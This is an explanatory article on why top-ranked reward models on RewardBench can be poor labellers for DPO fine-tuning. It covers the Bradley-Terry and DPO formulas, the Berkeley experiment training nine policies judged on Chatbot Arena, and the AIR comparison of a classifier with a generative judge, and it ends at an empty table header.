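# Why a top-ranked reward model can be a poor labeller: benchmark accuracy and fine-tuning gains

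## How reward models are ranked and how they label training data

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a number that estimates how good a person would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models to fine-tune chatbots because fine-tuning needs far more graded answers than people could provide. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model being trained, called the policy, learns from the reward model's scores.

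Public leaderboards rank reward models on a test with known correct answers. A developer may then use a top-ranked model to score ungraded responses, and those scores determine which responses the policy learns to imitate and which it learns to avoid.

### Classifiers and generative judges

A classifier reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and substitute a small layer, the head, that outputs one number. They train the result on preference pairs: prompts with two answers each, of which a person or another model has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two scores into the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

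$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a score of 3 is meaningless without a score for another answer to the same prompt. Scales also vary between models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, plotted the scores of many public reward models and found distributions with widely different shapes, few of them centred on zero.

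A generative judge is a language model prompted to grade answers, and it needs no special head. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known example prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. It tells the model to judge two answers impartially, ignore their length and order, explain itself briefly, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. With other prompts, the model rates a single answer. Such a judge is easy to set up, but its verdict can change when the two answers swap places, so careful users run each comparison in both orders.

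### The test

One benchmark item consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the item counts as a win if the better answer gets the higher score. Ranking accuracy is the share of wins. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, call it the primary metric for reward models and define it for items with one better answer $y^+$ and any number $K$ of worse ones:

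$$\text{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{S} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ r(x,y^+) > \max_{k \le K} r(x,y_k^-) \Big\}$$

$S$ is the set of items, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched in March 2024, was the first public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Each item pairs a better answer with one worse answer, so random guessing scores 50%. Its roughly 3,000 items fall into four categories, and Lambert and colleagues built the pairs differently in each.

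The Chat items (358) mostly pair an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model. In one subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the better answers and the much smaller Alpaca 7B wrote all the worse ones. Another subset pairs two models whose answers have nearly the same average length, so a reward model can't score well on it just by preferring long answers. Chat Hard (456 items) contains pairs that are closer in quality or designed to mislead. In its largest subset, the rejected answer is fluent but responds to a slightly different instruction. In Safety (740 items), refusal is the right answer to dangerous or offensive requests, but the wrong answer to 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Reasoning (1,431 items) pairs correct code with a buggy version of the same code, in six programming languages, and human solutions to mathematics problems with faulty ones from a model.

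In one item from the Safety category, a user asks why llamas should not be allowed on the same airplane as white people. The better answer says there is no such reason and that airlines do not usually carry llamas. The worse answer disclaims personal opinions and warns against racial discrimination. Suppose a reward model gives the better answer 1.4 and the worse one 0.6. The item counts as one win because the better answer scored higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a probability of $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 69%, that the better answer is preferable. Scores of 9.0 and 0.6, or 0.61 and 0.60, would also have counted as one win.

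People checked the pairs by hand and rejected about a tenth of the MT-Bench material, but some of the pairs that passed still contain errors. For example, Lambert and colleagues kept an item about counting how often certain words occur in a paragraph about the Amazon. The word "Amazon" occurs seven times, but the chosen answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one, so a reward model is marked correct for preferring the less inaccurate of two wrong answers.

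The overall score averages the categories, so it can hide weak results. Starling-RM-34B, the leader at launch, scored 96.9 on Chat but was right on only 31.3% of the Chat Hard items with a slightly different instruction, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The overall score also depends on which categories are included. The 2024 paper included a fifth category, test sets from older preference data, at half weight, which gave the model ArmoRM a score of 89.0. Without that category, ArmoRM averages 90.8.

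### Leaderboards in 2024 and benchmarks in 2026

The 2024 standings are out of date, but much of the research on labelling used the models that topped them. ArmoRM was the best open model in the RewardBench paper. In June 2024 Nemotron-4-340B-Reward took first place with 92.0, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). By October a model from Skywork AI led with 93.8.

Its developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), were cautious about that score. In *Skywork-Reward*, they report learning from the RewardBench team that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. They removed the overlapping pairs and retrained, and the score rose to 94.3, which suggests that the overlap did not explain the model's success. Further data selection raised the score to 96.8, but they held that version back for testing. They wrote that it was unclear whether such high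 scores reflected overfitting to the benchmark or a better training signal.

As scores on RewardBench neared the maximum, Ai2 built a harder successor. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model one right answer and three wrong ones for most prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. It has 1,865 items in six domains, including factual accuracy and following precise instructions. Most of its prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

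Researchers in 2026 usually report results on several benchmarks. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative judges, uses eight, including both versions of RewardBench. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), from November, still pairs the original RewardBench with RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect an error in the content despite a polished style. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) adds JudgeBench, with 620 pairs judged on factual and logical correctness, and PPE, part of which provides 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions. Some tests are specialised, such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for law.

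A reward model's rank depends on the benchmark. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that the generative judge RM-R1 beats the classifier INF-ORM by 83.9 to 75.4 on RM-Bench but loses to it by 56.1 to 70.2 on JudgeBench. Classifiers have also lost their earlier lead over judges. In the 2024 paper, the best open judge scored 75.4 and the classifier ArmoRM scored 89.0. On RewardBench 2, *Skill-RM* reports 85.0 for a judge built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B and 84.1 for Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter classifier.

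### From scores to preference pairs

To label training data, a developer collects prompts, samples several answers to each, has the reward model score them, and marks one answer as chosen and another as rejected, often the highest and lowest scorers. For Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets, ArmoRM scored five answers per prompt, and the best and worst became the pair. Liu and colleagues reused such labels to train their leaderboard winner, and ArmoRM had labelled 59,539 of its 81,973 training pairs.

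The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Its derivation begins with the ordinary goal of RLHF, which is to raise the expected reward while keeping the policy $\pi$ close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

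$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy can therefore double as a reward model, and RewardBench ranks some DPO-trained policies on that basis. The last step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and the loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is

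$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_c - h_r)\big), \qquad h_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \quad \text{for } i = c, r$$

The loss is computed from probabilities under the policy and the frozen starting model, and the labeller's score does not appear in it. The labeller only decides which answer gets the subscript $c$ and which gets $r$. At the first training step $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair, whether the labeller scored the two answers five points apart or a hundredth of a point apart. Later the pairs get different weights in the update, but those weights depend on how the policy itself currently orders the two answers.

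Scores can still influence which pairs enter the dataset. Liu and colleagues kept only the top 30% of Magpie's mathematics and coding pairs by average ArmoRM score. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from its 70-billion-parameter relatives. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and manually subtracted small amounts from the scores until the order matched their expectations. However, each model in Magpie also writes its own prompts, so the smaller model may have scored higher because it wrote easier ones.

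### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N

Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. In common algorithms such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training and the reward model scores each one. Each update raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it, in proportion to their distance from the average.

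The numbers below, invented for illustration, compare two reward models that agree completely on the order of four answers.

| Answer | Score, model A | Score, model B | DPO label, either model | A's score minus its average | B's score minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.54 | chosen | +2.0 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.51 | not used | +1.8 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.49 | not used | −0.8 | −0.01 |
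| 4 | −2.0 | 0.46 | rejected | −3.0 | −0.04 |

The two models give the same DPO training because they produce the same pair. In reinforcement learning, Model A's scores push the policy toward answer 1 about fifty times harder than Model B's, which is why reward variance, the spread of scores over a policy's likely answers, matters there. GRPO removes this difference in scale by dividing by the spread within each group of answers, but it keeps the relative spacing of the scores. Under A, the second answer still gets nearly as strong a push as the first, while under B it gets a quarter of that push.

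Best-of-N involves no training. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Like DPO labelling, it depends only on the order of the scores, but here only the top answer matters, so models A and B would both return answer 1. Leaderboard scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven standard tests, and a model's average result correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

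### The assumption, and a decision that rested on it

Ranking accuracy measures how often a reward model puts two answers in the right order, and DPO uses only that order from the labeller. If the answers to be labelled are about as hard to tell apart as those in the benchmark, a model with 94% accuracy should mislabel about 6 pairs in 100 and a model with 75% accuracy about 25. The policy trained on the cleaner labels should then turn out better. Picking a labeller by rank relies on this assumption of similar difficulty, which is doubtful.

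Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), left for future work the question of how a reward model's score relates to the quality of the trained policy, and the RewardBench paper called studying it a crucial next step. Malik and colleagues have since run reinforcement learning with reward models of different ranks, and they advise against simply taking the top one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) still treats the link between score and policy quality as a fundamental question.

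Developers had to choose labellers in the meantime, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4 340B. More than 98% of the model's fine-tuning data was synthetic, so the labeller had great influence. When a prompt had a checkable answer, as in school mathematics, NVIDIA labelled the responses by checking them. For other prompts, it first had a generative judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order, and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. It later switched to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a classifier whose head outputs five ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, which are combined into one score by a weighted sum.

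NVIDIA justified the switch with results on one kind of pair in RewardBench, Chat Hard, which it considered especially important for ranking synthetic answers. The reward model was right on 87% of these pairs and the judge on 54%, which is close to guessing. Stronger judges existed, since in NVIDIA's own table Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 80.6 on Chat Hard and three versions of GPT-4 score between 70 and 76. On the older preference test sets, most of which record human choices, the new labeller scored 67.4, the lowest of the six models with a result. NVIDIA says this is probably because it had not trained on data from those sets, and because human annotators disagree so often on such data that high scores are hard to reach.

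Once the reward model was labelling the data, NVIDIA objected that DPO ignored how far apart the reward model scored the two answers. DPO pushed the policy away from rejected answers as if they were bad, even when they were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. NVIDIA therefore devised a variant, reward-aware preference optimization, which trains the policy to make its own margin between the two answers match the gap between the reward model's scores. After three rounds, the share of prompts on which the policy followed every checkable instruction rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. The first round alone raised it to 78.2%, but that round also used 300,000 pairs, compared with 160,000 for DPO, and a looser quality filter, so the figures do not separate the effect of the score gap from the effect of more data.

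## Nine reward models label the same prompts

Researchers can test directly whether a high-ranking reward model is a good labeller by having several reward models label the same answers, training a copy of the same policy on each set of labels, and asking people which copies they prefer. They rarely do this because each labeller requires a training run and a couple of thousand human votes. In September 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, did it with nine well-known reward models, five of which ranked in the top seven on RewardBench. People clearly preferred the trained policy to the starting model for all four of the lower-ranked reward models, but for none of the top five.

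Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* to check their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They wanted to know which measurements of a reward model predict a better policy, so they needed policies whose quality people had judged. They chose popular, recent reward models that scored well on RewardBench, because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart, and excluded any that specialised in a single subject.

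### How each labeller built its dataset

The starting policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Meta had already fine-tuned. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts for it, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Another 500 came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 500 from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

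The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, 128,000 in all. Frick and colleagues drew a new temperature between 0 and 1.3 for each answer to make the answers differ more. Temperature controls how often a language model picks something other than its most likely next word.

Each reward model then scored all 128,000 answers, and its scores were used to build a separate dataset. The model's top-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen answer. To pick the rejected answer, Frick and colleagues drew a random rank $n$ and took the answer that the model had ranked $n$th. They fixed the random seed so that $n$ was the same for all nine models on each prompt. If $n$ is 6, for example, each model's sixth-ranked answer is rejected. That answer may differ between models, and one model may reject the answer that another chose.

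The shared seed removes one source of chance differences between labellers. With separate draws, one labeller might have received more pairs that match its top-ranked answer with its bottom-ranked one, where a mistake is unlikely, and another more pairs of near-equal answers. Choosing the rank at random also produces closer pairs than the usual practice of pairing the best answer with the worst. When $n$ is 2, for example, the pair consists of the labeller's two top-ranked answers.

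Frick and colleagues trained one copy of the policy on each of the nine datasets. They used the same DPO settings each time, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 64 pairs per update, which makes 125 updates per pass through the data. The policy had written every answer in the datasets, so any gain had to come from the labeller's choices among those answers rather than from copying a stronger model.

### The vote

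The nine trained policies ran on Chatbot Arena from 10 to 16 September 2024, together with three unmodified models from Meta: the starting policy, its 70-billion-parameter version and the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Visitors compared these twelve models only with one another. They saw the models' names only after voting, and the trained models had uninformative names ending in a number. An estimated 6,120 people cast 12,190 votes, and at least half of those people voted just once. Each model took part in about 2,030 comparisons.

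Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to whole language models instead of single answers. The scores follow the scale of chess ratings, on which the expected share of wins depends only on the gap:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

A model that leads by 38 points should win about 55% of comparisons, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%. A model that trails by 6 points should win about 49%.

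### The scores

The table shows each labeller's standing on RewardBench beside the Arena score of the policy trained on its labels. The RewardBench figures come from a list of the leaderboard's top seven that Skywork published with its reward models in September 2024. The last column gives expected win rates, calculated from the Arena scores with the formula above rather than counted from head-to-head votes.

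| Labeller | RewardBench score (place) | Arena score of its policy | 95% interval | Expected wins against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | outside the top seven | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 55% |
| Athene-RM-8B | outside the top seven | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 54% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | outside the top seven | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 54% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | outside the top seven | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 53% |
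| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 (5th) | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 52% |
| *None (starting policy)* | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 (3rd) | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 (1st) | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.3 (7th) | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 (4th) | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 49% |

The experiment included all five classifier reward models in the leaderboard's top seven, and they filled the bottom five places among the nine labellers. The other two models in the top seven, ranked second and sixth, were generative judges and were not included. The remaining four labellers either scored below 90.3 or had no entry on the leaderboard at the time.

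The best gains were large for a single round of training on 8,000 pairs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 1228, 50 points above the starting policy, and training on Athene-RM-70B's labels closed about three quarters of the gap to this model, which is nearly nine times as large. The scores reflect what visitors to Chatbot Arena prefer, so this does not show that the small model acquired most of the large one's knowledge. Training on InternLM2-7B's labels added 26 points. Meta's previous generation of the small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 1152, which is also 26 points below the starting policy, although it answered at a higher temperature than the rest.

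The intervals for the top four labellers lie entirely above the starting policy's, so their gains are hard to attribute to chance in the voting. ArmoRM's interval overlaps the starting policy's, so the votes are not enough to tell whether its 11-point gain is real.

The bottom four labellers produced no detectable gain, but there is no clear evidence that they did harm. Nemotron's policy trailed the starting policy by 6 points. If the two intervals are treated as independent, the true difference lies roughly between a loss of 19 points and a gain of 7, which corresponds to a win rate between 47% and 51%. The other three differences are at least as close to zero. The order among these four isn't meaningful either, because they span only 4 points, which is well within the noise.

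A developer who followed the leaderboard in September 2024 would have labelled with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and ended up with a policy no better than the one they started with. With labels from Athene-RM-70B, the same prompts, answers and computing time would have produced a policy that beats the Skywork-trained one in about 56% of comparisons.

A reward model's size predicted its fine-tuning gain no better than its rank did. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, came last, 28 points behind OffsetBias, which has 8 billion. The two Athene models differ almost ninefold in size, yet their policies finished 7 points apart. The 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points. Shared training data did not guarantee similar results either. Skywork lists the OffsetBias dataset among the training sources for its reward models, but those models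 gave no gain, while the OffsetBias model gave a gain of 22 points.

### The negative correlation

Frick and colleagues compared the labellers' rankings on RewardBench with the trained policies' rankings on Chatbot Arena. They report a negative correlation among top reward models, meaning that those ranked higher tended to train worse policies. They add that this correlation emerged as reward models improved, so RewardBench may have separated good labellers from bad ones when scores were lower.

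The evidence that the correlation is negative is weaker than the evidence that it is not positive. With nine data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in size to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Among the five labellers with a published score in the table, the correlation between that score and the Arena result is about −0.4, but removing ArmoRM alone makes it slightly positive.

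Most of the pattern comes from the split between the labellers inside the top seven and those outside it. If rank were unrelated to the outcome, the four outside the top seven would take the first four places by chance once in 126 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes nine unrelated reward models and six of the nine come in pairs from the same developer. The split also became apparent only after the results were in. It is strong enough to reject the idea that the leaderboard picks out the best labeller among strong candidates, but too weak to support choosing a labeller *because* it ranks low.

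The narrow choice of labellers also matters, because the five known scores lie within 3.5 points of one another, near the top of the scale. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, suspects that about 95% is as high as RewardBench's imperfect answer key allows, and that above that a better score may be luck on a few items. Even a useful test can fail to predict which candidate will do best when their scores are this close. Similarly, entrance scores can be poor predictors of grades among the students a selective university admits, yet still separate those students from the applicants it turned away.

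Frick and colleagues could have checked this by training policies with weak labellers. They ran several on PPE's tests, including an early Starling model with 7 billion parameters and a dummy called NaiveVerbosityModel, but trained no policies with them. So the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model that scores 70 on RewardBench labels worse than one that scores 90.

### Style, authorship and a possible bug

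Visitors to Chatbot Arena tend to reward long, well-formatted answers, so a labeller might win by favouring length and bullet points. To test for this, Frick and colleagues recalculated the scores with a method called style control. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

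where $\theta$ is a model's strength, $s$ describes the length and markdown formatting of its answer, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters care about these. The fit estimates all of them together, so that $\theta$ reflects what remains once length and formatting have had their share. The correction can matter a good deal in general. When LMArena, the team behind the website, applied it to the public leaderboard of chatbots, the ranking changed.

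Controlling for style changes little here. The starting policy's score moves from 1178 to 1177. Athene-RM-70B's policy falls from 1216 to 1209, which shrinks its gain from 38 points to 32, so style accounted for about a sixth of its advantage. InternLM2-7B keeps 24 of its 26 points and OffsetBias 20 of its 22, while ArmoRM's gain drops to 8. The bottom four now trail the starting policy by 6 or 7 points each, still within the noise. The four labellers outside the top seven still lead, and their intervals still lie entirely above the starting policy's.

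Style control corrects only for the style features it measures. A confident tone, flattery or a friendly opening can also win votes, and these would still be counted as quality. Style control can also remove too much, since some questions need a table or a longer explanation.

The two winning reward models may have had an advantage because of their training data. Four of the nine people who wrote the PPE paper, Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu, had also helped to create Athene, which Nexusflow released in July 2024. Wang pointed to this overlap when discussing Athene's first place on PPE's tests, and noted that it is unclear whether Athene's training data came from the same source as the benchmark. Seven eighths of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and visitors to the same website judged the results, so a reward model trained on such visitors' earlier votes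 would have had an advantage there too. Wang also has an interest in the comparison, having co-written the paper that Frick and colleagues cite as the source of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which came last.

A labeller's familiarity with the audience would help if the finished chatbot served similar people, but it would also make Athene's lead a poor measure of general skill. The case against the leaderboard holds even without the two Athene models. The best remaining labellers are InternLM2-7B and OffsetBias, both from other developers. Policies trained on their labels still beat the starting policy and those trained on labels from any of the leaderboard's top seven.

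A software bug may have affected Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, one of those that produced no gain. On the model's page, Skywork warns users to switch away from the default implementation of attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another, because a bug in it could seriously degrade the model's scores. A labeller running with that default would perform worse than its leaderboard rank implies. The 27-billion-parameter model scored lower than its 8-billion-parameter sibling on PPE's correctness test, 56% against 61%, although it ranks higher on RewardBench. The bug could explain this, but so could the model transferring badly to new material. In any case, Skywork gives no such warning for the smaller model, which placed third on RewardBench and also produced no gain.

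Benchmark contamination is a less likely explanation. The experiment used the first version of the Skywork models, whose training data included pairs suspected of contamination, but the version retrained without those pairs scored no lower on RewardBench.

### What one training run per labeller leaves open

The intervals in the table cover only random variation in the votes. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per labeller, and a second run with the same labels but a different random order of the data would have given a somewhat different policy. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the intervals show, by an unknown amount. A gap of 30 or 40 points would probably remain after accounting for this, but ArmoRM's gap of 11 points might not.

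The experiment also lacks a control with uninformative labels. Suppose Frick and colleagues had trained a tenth policy on pairs labelled by coin toss. If it had scored 1150, Nemotron's 1172 would mean that its labels were useful and made up for damage done by the training itself. If it had scored 1178, Nemotron's labels would have been no better than random ones. Without this control, a result near the starting point fits either explanation. The comparison between labellers is unaffected, because all nine policies went through the same procedure.

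Frick and colleagues also used the same DPO settings for all nine labellers. A labeller whose choices differ more from the policy's usual responses might have needed gentler training or more of it. A developer who tuned the settings for each labeller might therefore get better results from a low-placed one than they did.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They tested only one starting model, which was already well trained and so had less room to improve than a raw model. They also used only DPO, on answers written before training began. Reinforcement learning gives the policy many more chances to find and exploit a reward model's weaknesses, and they say such methods may require different qualities in a reward model. A reward model that worked well as a labeller for DPO might therefore not do well in reinforcement learning, and the four that produced no gain with DPO might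 still be useful there.

### Experiments since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole design, which combined public reward models labelling a fixed set of answers, DPO training and a blind human vote. Several have also varied only the reward model, and some of these fix weaknesses in the original.

Shang and colleagues used four starting policies from three model families and repeated each combination of policy and reward model three times with different random seeds, which avoids relying on a single starting model or a single run. But they trained by reinforcement learning and used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. They checked the results by having GPT-4 compare answers to 500 prompts from before and after training, using one run per combination. OpenAI withdrew that version of GPT-4 before they had finished, so a newer version judged the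 remaining policy's answers. *Personalized RewardBench* also compares benchmark scores with the results of reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and it criticises earlier work for relying on generic verdicts from language models.

*EnGRICH* (October 2026), which covers training generative judges with written human critiques, has the most tightly controlled comparison. It tests four judges that differ in how they were trained. Each judge guides the training of an identical policy on identical prompts by running a tournament among the policy's answers, in which an answer is eliminated after two losses. The four policies are then scored on standard benchmarks with independent evaluators, again without human votes. Because the four judges are variants made for the paper, the comparison is better evidence about training methods than about choosing from a public leaderboard.

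Later studies have mostly found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found one in a synthetic setting, though reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with a range of generative judges and correlated the policies' results with the judges' accuracy on three benchmarks. The correlation was 0.38 for RewardBench 2, 0.37 for HelpSteer3 (a set of human preferences) and 0.22 for the human votes in PPE. The judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between 73% and 76%, much as the leading scores on RewardBench had bunched together in 2024.

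These figures are compatible with what Frick and colleagues saw. If accuracy helps a little on average and individual reward models differ widely, a ranking by accuracy can easily put nine strong labellers in the wrong order. A correlation of 0.38 means that accuracy accounts for only about 14% of the variation in results, so the top-ranked model can still be a bad choice.

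## Classifier scores against a language model's ratings

All nine labellers in the Berkeley experiment were classifiers, so it did not test a generative judge. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the classifier that ranked first on RewardBench with a generative judge, an ordinary chat model that ranked 40th. They had both models score answers to the same prompts, then trained a policy on each set of labels. The policy trained on the chat model's labels did better on every benchmark.

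The classifier was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, the retrained version of Skywork's larger model, which scored 94.3 on RewardBench. The judge was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0. Going by these scores, the judge should mislabel nearly three times as many pairs as the classifier. The judge was given a short prompt to rate the overall quality of one answer from 0 to 9, without giving reasons.

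The policy was Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2 that had been trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. He and colleagues took prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations and answers from a pool of 17 open models, including the policy. Each labeller scored four answers per prompt. The policy was then trained with DPO for one pass over 30,000 of the resulting pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$.

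Six benchmarks measured the outcome. Four of them (MT-Bench, ArenaHard, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench) consist of open-ended requests, and versions of GPT-4 grade the answers. The other two, LiveBench and the Eurus suite, mostly check answers to mathematics, coding and reasoning problems against known solutions. The judge's policy scored an average of 1.4 points higher on a 100-point scale.

The classifier's labels still produced most of the gain that the judge's ratings did. On five of the six benchmarks, the untrained policy averages 34.0 and the policy trained on the judge's ratings averages 43.5, so the classifier's deficit of 1.4 points is small compared with the 9.5-point gain. In the Berkeley experiment, labels from an earlier version of this classifier had brought no gain. The policy in that experiment had already been through Meta's full fine-tuning and learned only from its own answers,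 whereas Tulu-3-8B-SFT had more room to improve and could learn from stronger models.

A gap of 1.4 points is probably not due to chance. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting policy with five random seeds and found that the average score over four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They treat differences of 0.8 points or more as meaningful. Their benchmarks and training method differ from AIR's, so these figures are only a rough guide.

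Melikidze and colleagues found a similar case. Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter classifier scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the judge they were considering, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But when they used the classifier's scores as labels in early experiments, the trained policies became significantly worse, so they chose the judge. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that AIR's result was not limited to one classifier or to the original RewardBench.

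### Possible reasons for the judge's lead

He and colleagues suggest that RewardBench undervalues generative judges, which may generalise better to new material, and that predicting the next word captures the overall quality of an answer better than a scoring head does. Their experiment cannot confirm this because the two labellers also differ in size, underlying language model and training data. A proper test would use one language model both ways, with a scoring head and with a prompt.

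A simpler explanation is that a language model rating on a ten-value scale often gives two answers the same rating, which leaves no winner to train on. Rating gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common in AIR's data. Labelling with a language model therefore drops many close pairs automatically. A classifier's scores run to several decimal places and almost never tie, so it also labels pairs whose order is little better than a guess.

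He and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one of their other experiments bears on it. They replaced the Llama judge's whole-number ratings with fractional ones, computed from the probability $P_k$ that the judge gives to each rating $k$:

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,P_k$$

A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 would normally output 7, but weighting the ratings by their probabilities gives 7.4. These fractional scores almost never tie. With the same judge and rating prompt, they lowered the trained policy's average by 1.4 points, as much as switching to the classifier did. Averaging five randomly sampled ratings, which also breaks many ties, lowered it by 1.9 points. He and colleagues attribute these drops to random noise and quirks in how the model represents digits. Separating the explanations would require discarding the pairs with the smallest gaps in classifier score, at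 the same rate as the judge ties.

Ties cannot explain everything. Melikidze and colleagues found that their judge's whole-number ratings, averaged over four criteria, tied on 14.7% of pairs. They used fractional scores instead because these never tied, did better on RewardBench 2, and agreed more often with people. Even without ties, they preferred this judge to Skywork's classifier. They did not compare policies trained with each kind of score, so their choice of fractional scores does not contradict AIR's finding.

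Unlike a classifier, a judge can also be adapted to the task through its prompt. This flexibility does not seem to explain the judge's lead, because He and colleagues got that lead with the plainest of the six prompts they tried. The most detailed prompt lowered the policy's average by 3.1 points, more than twice the judge's lead, so with that prompt the judge would probably have done worse than the classifier.

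The result may also reflect preferences that language models share. If GPT-4 and Llama favour the same tone or layout, GPT-4 will rate a policy trained on Llama's ratings highly even if its answers are no better for people. He and colleagues had no human raters, so this too remains untested. The policy trained on Llama's ratings also led on LiveBench and Eurus, where such preferences hardly affect scores, so they can explain only part of the result.

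The classifier may also have been at a technical disadvantage. He and colleagues write that both models used the same rating prompt. A classifier normally reads only a conversation, so a prompt with instructions to output a number would have been unlike its training data. The attention bug that Skywork describes for its 27-billion-parameter model could also have degraded the scores.

### How to ask for ratings and choose pairs

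The choice of judge seems to matter less than how a developer uses its ratings. AIR notes that the team behind Tulu 3, the finished model that Ai2 built from the same starting policy, saw little difference between generative judges as labellers. In AIR's own results, replacing Llama with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge changed the policy's average only from 43.5 to 43.4.

The table lists how much AIR's other choices changed the policy's average. Apart from the first row, the labeller is always the Llama judge.

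| Choice | Better option | Worse option | Difference in points |
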